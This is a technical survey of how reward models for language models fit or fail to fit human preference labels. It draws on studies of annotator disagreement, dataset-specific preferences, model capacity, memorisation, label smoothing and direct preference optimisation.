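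Hidden context is easier to study when several people judge the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) analyses individual judgements from two such datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counts a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

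The researchers drew up ten categories of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 more from each to check their agreement, which was moderate (a kappa of about 0.6). A pair could belong to several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100%:

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
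| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. When told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt.

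*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error. The categories make this plausible but don't prove it, because the researchers inferred the reasons by reading the answers, and no annotator judged a pair twice. A person who chose the 356-word answer may always like detail, or may have hardly noticed the length. Knowing who the annotator is should help most when disagreements come from stable tastes in length and format, and least when someone overlooked an error.

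Reward models gave little sign of which pairs were contested. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, was almost as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.22 when the pair was contested, and 0.86 when most annotators called it a tie. For contested pairs with strong preferences on both sides, the scores differed by an average of 1.34.

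The researchers also tested whether a small margin could identify strongly contested pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49. The scores are below 0.5 because strongly contested pairs had slightly larger margins than the pairs they were compared with.

Developers often combine several annotators' labels by majority vote, which makes a three-to-one split look unanimous. On MultiPref, training on every individual label instead made the model less confident in general without teaching it where people disagree. Its average predicted probability for agreed preferences fell from 79% to 67%, and its score for identifying contested pairs fell from 0.46 to 0.44.

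Zhang and colleagues had more success with a model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer and learns from how many annotators held each preference. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and was about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models. Siththaranjan and colleagues' original training method also identified some contested pairs, but its accuracy was only 53% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, against 65% to 68% for Bradley–Terry. Several judgements per pair seem to make it much easier to learn where preferences diverge.

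### What seven datasets reward

Different groups of annotators can also follow different standards, which matters when developers mix their labels. To find these standards without deciding in advance what to look for, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method with three steps:

1. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with only a few features, then learns 32 ways in which answers in the dataset differ. On average, four features are active for any pair.
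2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature if the results correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

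They applied the method to Anthropic's dataset, PRISM, Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena, Reddit votes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open language model. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because embeddings probably don't represent correctness well.

A few features explain much of what a reward model can predict. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen winner as more likely to win than a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, the AUC was 0.672 for the features and 0.766 for a reward model with three billion parameters. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings.

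The average hides large differences between datasets. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on Anthropic's data. This may be partly because the features describe only the answers, and whether a refusal is good depends on the prompt. Adding interactions between prompt and answer raised the embeddings' AUC on Anthropic's data from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

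The features also matched many of the reasons people gave for their choices. In Community Alignment, 60% of 5,000 written explanations mentioned at least one of the four active features, while 33% mentioned at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. Three machine-learning researchers who were not involved in the study rated 47 of the most predictive features. By majority, they found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

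Some preferences conflict between datasets. In Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers it by 31 points, and in the pairs where this feature is strongest, users often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal of a toxic request. Jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. An informal tone helps on Chatbot Arena but hurts in PRISM.

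If a developer combines these datasets, the source of each comparison becomes hidden context. The reward model may infer the source from the prompt, as it did with Anthropic's two criteria. Otherwise, its scores will be a compromise between the datasets, and it will fail to fit many labels from the one with less influence on those scores.

Annotators' choices can also seem to express a value because of the prompts they were given. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, as when an answer recommended second-hand clothes to someone asking for elegant outfits for a formal event.

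Movva and colleagues then tried to correct the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena. They reversed the labels of up to 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while accuracy on other abilities, including maths and following instructions, did not change measurably. The original 8.9% was far below the 25% expected by chance, which shows that the reward model had learned the users' preference for unsafe answers very well and that labels can be easy to fit even if a developer considers them wrong.

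### How much misfit context could remove

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how preferences vary from person to person. People differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, a less even split than the one over short and long answers.

Knowing these preferences improved predictions only slightly. The researchers fitted a general model to annotators with few labels, then adjusted its weight on paragraphs for each of the other annotators, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. AUC on the person's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%. If that means a rise from 0.687, the features' AUC on this dataset, to 0.698, accuracy rises from about 63.5% to 64.3%, which eliminates about 2% of the errors. This estimate assumes that the model's predictions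 for winners and losers follow bell curves of equal width.

The gain from knowing an annotator's tastes is small because tastes usually change the odds without reversing the best guess. Suppose two answers differ by one standard deviation on the paragraph feature and are otherwise equal. The average annotator has a 41% chance of choosing the one with more paragraphs. The chance is 51% for someone whose liking for paragraphs is one standard deviation above average, and 31% for someone one standard deviation below. The model should still guess the answer with fewer paragraphs for the average annotator and the one below average, and for the one above average either guess is about equally likely to be right.

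Personalising every feature would help more. Movva and colleagues estimate that the paragraphs feature accounts for 13% to 33% of the variation in annotators' weights across 31 features. If accuracy gains grow in proportion to the variation covered, adjusting all 31 would add 2.4 to 6 points and remove about 7% to 16% of the errors. This estimate may be too high because some features overlap, or too low because 16 conversations give only a rough estimate of a person's tastes. Movva and colleagues also note that less interpretable methods of personalisation may achieve larger gains.

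Knowing the criterion can matter about as much as knowing the annotator. In an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a model trained only on helpfulness labels predicted helpfulness with 72.6% accuracy. This was 4.4 points higher, or about 14% fewer errors, than a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels without being told which was which. But they had to relabel half the data to hide the criterion, so a developer who supplied the criterion for Anthropic's original comparisons would probably gain much less.

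If knowing the annotator removed 7% to 16% of errors in Anthropic's data too, the share of training comparisons that OpenAssistant's network failed to fit would fall from 26% to about 22% to 24%. The true reduction could well be smaller, because Community Alignment's annotators were asked for conversations about values and chose between answers deliberately generated to reflect different values, which gave lasting differences between people more chance to affect their choices.

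## Whether the model is too small to fit the data

A reward model can be too small in two ways. It may have too few parameters to store its training labels, or it may lack the knowledge to recognise why one answer is better, for example when the other contains a false date or a subtle bug. Adding parameters is enough to solve the storage problem, but missing knowledge is harder to fix, because a model that can't detect the bug may memorise the label for that comparison and still misjudge the next buggy program.

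### Room for the labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image classifiers could memorize random labels. They took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters, trained with their usual settings, matched all the random labels, though it began to fit them only after several passes through the data. On new photographs it was right 9.8% of the time, about as often as guessing. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network matched 95% of the random labels.

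Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any outputs for n different inputs, each a list of d numbers. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so n is the number of answers. Anthropic's comparisons contain 321,600 conversations, and DeBERTa-v3-large represents a text with 1,024 numbers, so about 644,000 parameters would be enough. The network that failed to fit 26% of these comparisons has 435 million parameters, nearly 700 times as many. However, the proof doesn't show that training would find the parameters that fit the data, only that they exist.

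The model's estimated storage capacity also suggests that it is large enough to fit the labels. A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit, so the labels for the 160,800 comparisons carry at most 160,800 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates only 0.78 for its own small transformers. Even at the lower rate, 435 million parameters could store about 340 million bits, roughly 2,100 times the maximum in the labels.

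Storage capacity is a more serious concern when a developer trains only an adapter, a small set of new weights added to a frozen language model. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 32,768 trainable parameters, compared with about a million in the full matrix.

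Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much such adapters can store. They trained them on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so that every sequence contained exactly 704 bits. If the trained model can encode a sequence in fewer bits, it must have memorised the difference. Multiplying their rates by the number of trainable parameters gives the total storage:

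| Adapter | Frozen model | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, all linear layers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 550,000 | 2.53 | 1.39 million |
| Rank 1, feed-forward layers only | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 415,000 | 2.27 | 940,000 |
| Rank 3, attention layers only | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 406,000 | 0.53 | 215,000 |
| Rank 16, all layers | Small model, 2.2 million parameters | 197,000 | 3.40 | 670,000 |

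All four adapters could hold more than 160,800 bits, though the attention-only adapter could hold only slightly more, and it stored nothing at a higher learning rate. The rank-16 adapter reached its capacity only after about 32,000 passes through its training sequences, so ordinary training may store less than these capacities.

Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models memorised most of their training comparisons using LoRA adapters, so an adapter can have enough capacity to fit the data. When they repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model from the same family, the comparisons' memorisation scores correlated strongly with the original ones.

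If a developer trains only the final layer, the trained part of the model may be too small to fit the data. When the frozen layers represent each text as 1,024 numbers, the final layer has about 1,024 weights. A 1965 result by Thomas Cover implies that such a layer could typically fit random labels on only about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, it can fit only labels that follow patterns already present in the frozen representation.

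Even networks that perfectly memorise the same random labels make substantially different predictions on unseen inputs, according to *Memorization in image classification* (2026).

### What larger models learn

Held-out accuracy is a better test of knowledge. In 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported results for seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of model size added about 1.8 percentage points of held-out accuracy, and each doubling of the data added about 1.1. That amounts to about 11 points over the full range of model sizes and 3 over the full range of data.

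Some of the gain came from understanding the text better. When the researchers swapped the roles of people in a summary, so that it attributed actions to the wrong person, a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 97.2% of the time. When labellers made minimal edits to improve a summary, the smaller model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the larger one 82.8%, while other people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

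Newer measurements show that the benefit of size depends heavily on what the labels record. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, using votes as labels and a single pass through the data. On tests with right answers, such as maths and programming, the smallest model did not improve as it saw more data. The seven-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, while the largest improved on all. On tests of people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences, no model kept improving.

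Wang and colleagues also trained models directly on a public collection of about 800,000 comparisons, without the forum data. This gives a cleaner comparison between sizes:

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' votes on Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 68.1% | 6% |
| Factual errors inserted into answers | 82.2% | 85.7% | 20% |
| Programming | 65.4% | 72.2% | 20% |
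| Specialist knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0% | 79.0% | 35% |
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 87.8% | 48% |
| Maths (PPE) | 79.0% | 79.4% | 2% |

The scores are adjusted for length and formatting. The larger model's advantage is greatest on tests where one answer is objectively wrong, except for the second maths test. Its gain on users' votes is small, as one would expect if most of the remaining errors come from voters' tastes and inconsistency. The researchers suggest that style also matters, because some voters like long, heavily formatted answers and the larger models trained on forum data rely less on length and formatting.

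The same pattern appears when the labels don't reflect anyone's preferences. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trains reward models to distinguish answers written by different language models, and the validation loss falls steadily as the reward models get larger.

Noisy labels can leave a reward model of any size with many errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score 300,000 pairs of answers. The higher-scoring answer always won in one version of the dataset, while in the other the winner was drawn at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The 70-billion-parameter model would therefore contradict about a third of the random labels, although they were generated from its own scores. Human labels may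 be more or less noisy, since the figure depends on how far apart the scores are. But a smaller model that makes this many errors on such data isn't necessarily too small.

### Comparisons that are hard for every model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some comparisons are too difficult for the model being trained and do harm. They used direct preference optimisation, in which an answer's implied score is proportional to how much training increased the logarithm of its probability, so each comparison still has a margin.

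They trained four language models with two to nine billion parameters, each on ten different subsets of the data. They counted a comparison as learned at the step after which its margin stayed above 0.4. They measured this on 300 comparisons that the models didn't train on, so that the order of the training data wouldn't affect the result. Across the 40 runs, the models learned the comparisons in much the same order.

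Checking every comparison after every training step takes a lot of compute, so the researchers looked for a measure of difficulty that takes less. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half and recorded its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged each comparison's three losses. The average loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the average step at which a comparison was learned.

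Next they trained models on the comparisons in order from easy to hard. The language models' answers got better at first, then worse once training reached the hard comparisons. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60%, in random order, worked about as well as stopping before the decline, so the hard comparisons seem to have caused the decline, rather than the order.

To test whether the damage depends on model size, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 7,000 comparisons, again ordered from easy to hard, with ten runs per size. They used a separate reward model to measure how often each model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, and fitted a parabola to the results. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that larger models can learn from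 harder comparisons because they have more capacity.

"Capacity" here can't mean the ability to memorize labels, because the models went through the data only once and the scoring model had not trained on the comparisons whose difficulty it scored. A comparison counts as hard if a model trained on other comparisons predicts a different label from the dataset's. This can happen because the model lacks knowledge or because the dataset's label is wrong.

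### Whether wrong labels would look the same

A mislabelled comparison would also be hard in nearly every run, because it contradicts the pattern in the correctly labelled ones. Gao and colleagues tested this explanation by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of comparisons. The decline still occurred, so they conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause.

The result is compatible with a lot of label noise, because flipping those labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong to begin with. If 40% were wrong, flipping them all would make 60% wrong. If annotators chose at random, flipping would make no difference on average.

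In a second, more informative test on a larger dataset, the researchers flipped only the labels that a separate reward model identified as wrong. This raised one seven-billion-parameter model's win rate from 12.5% to 13.1%, while training on the easiest half of the data raised it to 28.9%. Clear labelling errors that another reward model can detect therefore seem to explain little of the benefit of training on the easier half. But when two answers are equally good, either label is arbitrary, so flipping it can't help, while dropping the comparison removes it.

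The examples in the paper's appendix suggest that both explanations are partly right. The three examples from around the point where performance begins to decline have correct labels but require long addition, logical inference or translation from Japanese into Filipino. Among the three hardest examples, at least two labels look wrong. One prompt gives a short text about World Cup tickets and asks whether a further sentence follows from it. The rejected answer is simply "Yes", while the chosen one chatters excitedly about passports and never picks an option. In the three easiest comparisons, similar childish chatter is the rejected answer, so a model that has learned to reject it will get the World Cup comparison wrong.

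A model can also be slow to learn a comparison that is neither complex nor mislabelled, because it goes against a simple rule that usually works, such as preferring the longer answer. Early in training, WorldPM's models were right about 82% of the time when the chosen answer was the longer one but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Accuracy on comparisons where the shorter answer was chosen then rose slowly.

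Wrong labels could account for part of the difference between model sizes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) flipped random labels in Anthropic's dataset and measured what share had to be flipped to halve a reward model's average margin. The share was about 16% for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma-2-2B, which is larger. The two networks also differ in design, so size may not be the reason. But if larger models do tolerate bad labels better, they could train further into the hard comparisons before getting worse, even if they were no better at judging those comparisons.

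The 64%, 71% and 81% could also have more than one cause. Larger models could be learning from the difficult but correct comparisons in the middle, while the mislabelled ones at the end harm all three sizes. Retraining on expert-checked hard comparisons would distinguish between the explanations. If the harm persisted with correct labels and shrank with model size, the case for limited knowledge would be much stronger.

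### Models that reason before judging

Some answers may be hard to judge because their faults take work to find. A reasoning reward model, which writes out an analysis before giving its verdict, might judge them better. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that such models improved steadily on three benchmarks as their size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. In two families of ordinary reward models, however, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat versions with 20 or 27 billion. These families also differ in their training data, so the contrast is only suggestive.

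Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories, either with or without reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, so disagreement between people did not directly affect them. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs. A reasoning judge with four billion parameters reached 83.2%, up from 60.0% before training. Some of its remaining errors may be on near-ties, where the label depended on quirks of the larger model.

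The reasoning judges' advantage may not come entirely from reasoning, because they were also trained differently. They learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict, while the other judges learned by imitating correct verdicts. Both kinds also read the two stories together, so the experiment doesn't show how many comparisons a model would get wrong if it scored each story separately.

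Higher accuracy didn't make the judges more useful for training. When Raychev and colleagues used them to train language models to write stories, the 32-billion-parameter model rated the peak result from judges without reasoning higher in seven of eight settings. One reasoning judge also worked better at 79.2% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The advantage of judges without reasoning may depend on which model rates the stories, because a different language model picked the stories from models trained with them in only 42 of 80 pairs.

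### How much of the misfit a larger model could remove

If limited capacity causes misfit, larger models trained on the same comparisons for the same number of epochs should fit more of them. None of these studies reports training accuracy across model sizes, so they don't test this prediction directly. For OpenAssistant's model, held-out accuracy is a reasonable substitute for training accuracy because the model memorised little.

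If that network were ten times larger, with about four billion parameters, its accuracy would rise by about 6 points at the rate Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries, and the unfit share would fall from 26% to 20%. If the larger size removed only 6% of the errors, as it did for votes on Chatbot Arena, the share would fall to about 24.5%. The smaller gain comes from much larger models, which may have had less left to learn, but Anthropic's crowdworkers, like Arena voters, were expressing preferences rather than checking facts. Limited knowledge could therefore explain a noticeable part of the 26%, but probably not most of it.

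## How training stops short of memorising the labels

Most developers train a reward model for only one epoch, so every comparison is new to the network, which can predict the label only from patterns in earlier comparisons. From the second epoch onwards, the comparisons repeat, and the network can lower its loss by memorising individual labels, which does little to improve its predictions on new comparisons.

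### Why individual labels take several passes

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 comparisons between a courteous answer and a curt one were labelled in favour of courtesy. All 100 affect the score for courtesy, so it settles quickly, with the courteous answer about 1 ahead. After that, training mostly changes the part of each margin that is specific to that pair of texts. A comparison labelled in favour of the curt answer is fitted only when this part favours the curt answer by slightly more than 1, enough to outweigh the lead for courtesy.

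How long this takes depends on the learning rate and on how different the two texts are. Suppose a full-strength push adds 0.5 to a comparison's margin through the part private to that comparison. The actual pushes on the 27 dissenting comparisons are weaker, starting at 73% of full strength and falling to 50% as the margins approach zero. If the score for courtesy readjusts immediately after each pass, these comparisons get positive margins on the fourth pass. If a full-strength push adds only 0.1, they need about 18 passes. In both cases, a developer who stops after one epoch gets a model that fits none of the 27.

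Memorising does no harm in this example because the parts private to each answer don't overlap. In a real network they do overlap, so strengthening them to fit an odd label also shifts the scores of unrelated answers. Memorising also generally widens margins, which increases the loss on new comparisons the model gets wrong, so the held-out loss can rise even while held-out accuracy stays the same.

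Zhu and colleagues prove that fully minimising the training loss can make the loss on new comparisons arbitrarily large. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, they construct a case with three options in which this has at least a 9% chance of happening. As in their earlier example with three options, the cause is a single label that favours the worse option.

### How many epochs developers use

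*Command A* (2025), which describes Cohere's language model for businesses, reports that the company's reward models memorised so much that their performance collapsed during a second epoch on the same data. Cohere therefore trained its reward model in two stages on different data. The first stage was a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality comparisons and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high. When model-generated labels for the second stage contradicted the human ones, Cohere moved those comparisons to the first stage, so the final stage contained fewer labels that a reward model would have to memorise.

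A second epoch doesn't always make a reward model worse. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with different learning rates, numbers of epochs, starting models and datasets, then picked the best one for each combination of starting model and data. Eight of those 18 had trained for two epochs. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and several of those that worked well had trained for more than one epoch.

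Both results can be right. The benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, so memorising some odd human labels may barely lower its score. The learning rate also affects how much a model memorises. In the courtesy example, a model trained for two passes with small steps memorises no more than one trained for a single pass with steps twice as large, so the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to how closely a model fits its labels.

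### What regularisation does to the margin

Early stopping limits how far the private parts can grow, but the limit disappears if training continues. Label smoothing changes the target instead. Ordinary training treats each label as certain, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. With smoothing, the developer sets the probability of the label to 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, and the loss becomes

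loss = −(1 − ε) ln σ(m) − ε ln σ(−m).

This loss is lowest when the predicted probability is exactly 1 − ε, at a margin of ln((1 − ε)/ε). The push on the margin is σ(−m) − ε, which turns negative once the margin exceeds that value:

| ε | Margin with the lowest loss | Push at a margin of 1 | Push at a margin of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
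| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

Smoothing therefore stops margins from growing without end, but the best margin stays positive as long as ε is below 0.5, so the loss is still lowest when the model fits every comparison. Smoothing doesn't delay the fit much either. In the courtesy example, an ε of 0.1 lowers the lead for courtesy from 1 to about 0.77 and weakens the push to fit the dissenting labels. These two effects nearly cancel, so the dissenting labels take about as many passes to fit as they do without smoothing.

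Cohere used a target of 0.999 for its most reliable labels, which corresponds to a margin of 6.9, and 0.5 for ties, which means equal scores. Other targets depended on how strongly the annotator preferred the answer. *GRAM* (2025) applies a form of label smoothing to a generative reward model, a language model that predicts which of two answers is better. Smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on one test and from 82.1% to 83.6% on another. It worked best with an ε of about 0.01, which still allows margins of up to 4.6.

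Weight decay can permanently prevent a model from fitting some labels. It adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the total loss, so each weight shrinks towards zero unless the data keeps pushing it away. A hundred comparisons support the weight for courtesy, while only one supports each private part. Let s be the squared length of a private part. At a margin of zero, the push from the data is 0.5, so the private part can add at most s/(2λ) to the margin. If λ is more than about half of s, this is too little to overcome the lead for courtesy, and the model never fits the dissenting labels, however long it trains.

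As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose changing the labels during training. After each epoch, every label is replaced with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. In their experiments with neural networks, the prediction had a weight of 0.7. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.2 after the first epoch, the new target is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and from then on training favours the answer originally labelled as worse. Any label with a predicted probability below about 0.29 flips after one update.

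The method was tested on Anthropic's prompts and answers, with new labels generated by a six-billion-parameter reward model. Its loss on new comparisons kept falling after ordinary training had begun to overfit. The method can train for longer partly because it stops fitting the labels that conflict most strongly with the model's predictions.

### Measuring memorisation

Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models on PRISM and Community Alignment repeatedly in order to measure how much a prediction depends on having seen the comparison in training. They define counterfactual memorisation as

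CM = E[p | comparison in the training data] − E[p | comparison held out],

where p is the predicted probability of the label and E is the average over the relevant training runs, either the 20 that included the comparison or the five that held it out.

This score measures changes in probability, including those that don't change which answer the model ranks higher. If p rises from 0.73 to 0.95 when the comparison is in the training data, memorisation is 0.22, but the model ranks the answers correctly either way. If p rises from 0.40 to 0.62, memorisation is also 0.22, but the comparison goes from unfitted to fitted.

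Before the three epochs on comparisons, the researchers trained each model for one epoch to imitate the chosen answers. Their adapters had 22.5 million parameters, about 2% of each model's total. The second and third epochs on comparisons lowered held-out accuracy:

| Dataset | Held-out accuracy after one epoch | Held-out accuracy after three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 65% | 63% |
| Community Alignment | 72% | 69% |

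Most training labels had a high predicted probability by then, but Verhoeven and colleagues don't report what share of training comparisons still had negative margins. Some labels had low probabilities both when the model trained on them and when they were held out.

Fitting most of the labels therefore lowered held-out accuracy by 2 to 3 points. If OpenAssistant's network had behaved similarly, fitting most of the 26% of training preferences it missed would have lowered its accuracy on new comparisons from 69% to about 66% or 67%. A developer who wants accurate scores for new answers has reason to leave some training preferences unfitted.

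### Which comparisons models memorise

To find out what makes a comparison need memorising, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated every answer with 84 features, such as length, emotion, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They then trained a small network to predict each comparison's memorisation from these features and the datasets' information about users and conversations. The network explained 39% of the variation on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

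Comparisons that broke a simple rule needed more memorising. When the chosen answer was the longer or more complex one, the reward models usually predicted the label even if they hadn't been trained on that comparison. When it was the shorter or simpler one, they did much better if the comparison was in the training data. The most heavily memorised comparisons in PRISM often had very brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word. The reward models also learned that people prefer answers that comply, and had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal.

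On PRISM, the reward models also learned to recognise the style of the language models that people usually liked. When someone rejected an answer from a popular model, the reward model did far worse if it hadn't seen that comparison in training. These rejections are like the 27 dissenting labels in the courtesy example. In both cases a shared feature predicts the opposite label, so only the private part can fit them.

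In Community Alignment, the reward models were unusually bad at predicting unseen choices by people with no more than a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these people's English or the topics they discussed. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which may have affected their prompts or choices in some other way. The models' input includes neither education nor recruitment wave, so this is another case of hidden context.

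Verhoeven and colleagues also conclude that reward models misallocate memorisation to easy comparisons. They found more memorisation when the margin, the gap between a person's ratings of the two answers, was large. On PRISM, the predicted probability of training labels rose steadily with this margin, while that of held-out labels hardly changed except at the extremes. They think a good reward model would use general rules for easy comparisons and save memorisation for close or controversial ones.

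This conclusion is less secure than the one about shortcuts. On PRISM, the researchers included the rating gap in the training objective, as Meta had done for Llama 2, so the objective may have produced part of the pattern. Community Alignment doesn't record how strong a preference was, so they estimated it from prompts that several people had answered. A low margin there means people chose different answers, so some of those labels may contradict one another. Memorising close comparisons may also be of little use.

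The held-out probabilities are also noisy, because each is an average over only five runs. But the same features mattered most when the researchers repeated the work on a smaller scale with three-billion-parameter models, which memorised slightly more and predicted unseen labels hardly any better.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, in 2023. It starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the language model before this training. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best language model gives each answer y the probability

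π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the probability under the reference model and Z is a constant for each prompt. Solving for the score gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in a comparison. Write Δ for the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability minus that of the rejected answer. The margin is then

m = β(Δ_model − Δ_ref),

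and training minimises the same loss as for an ordinary reward model. The score r(y) is called the implicit reward.

There are now two ways to decide whether the model ranks a pair correctly. By implicit reward, it is right if the margin is positive, which means that training has raised Δ above its starting value. By likelihood, it is right if Δ_model itself is positive, so that the model is more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. With a β of 0.1, the two can easily disagree:

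| Δ before training | Δ after training | Margin | By implicit reward | By likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| −5 | 5 | 1 | Right | Right |
| 5 | 2 | −0.3 | Wrong | Right |

Only the ranking by implicit reward matches the definition of fit used for reward models. An accuracy based on likelihood can't be compared with the 74% for OpenAssistant's network, even if both come from the same preference pairs.

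### Why likelihood rankings rarely change

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, ranked answers by likelihood because a language model samples its answers by likelihood and doesn't use the implicit reward. They found that most of the leading open models of the time, trained by DPO or reinforcement learning, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. They also estimated what perfect training would achieve on AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair:

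| Model | Accuracy by likelihood | Accuracy adjusted for length | Idealised accuracy by likelihood, median and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% (90–100%) |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 53% | 99% (91–100%) |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% (67–100%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% (91–100%) |

The accuracies of 40% to 42% are below chance largely because people usually prefer the longer answer, and longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods, since an answer's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adjusting for length raises accuracy to just above 50%.

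The idealised accuracy comes from the formula for the best language model. If a share α of annotators prefer the chosen answer, perfect training gives

Δ_ideal = Δ_ref + (1/β) ln(α/(1 − α)).

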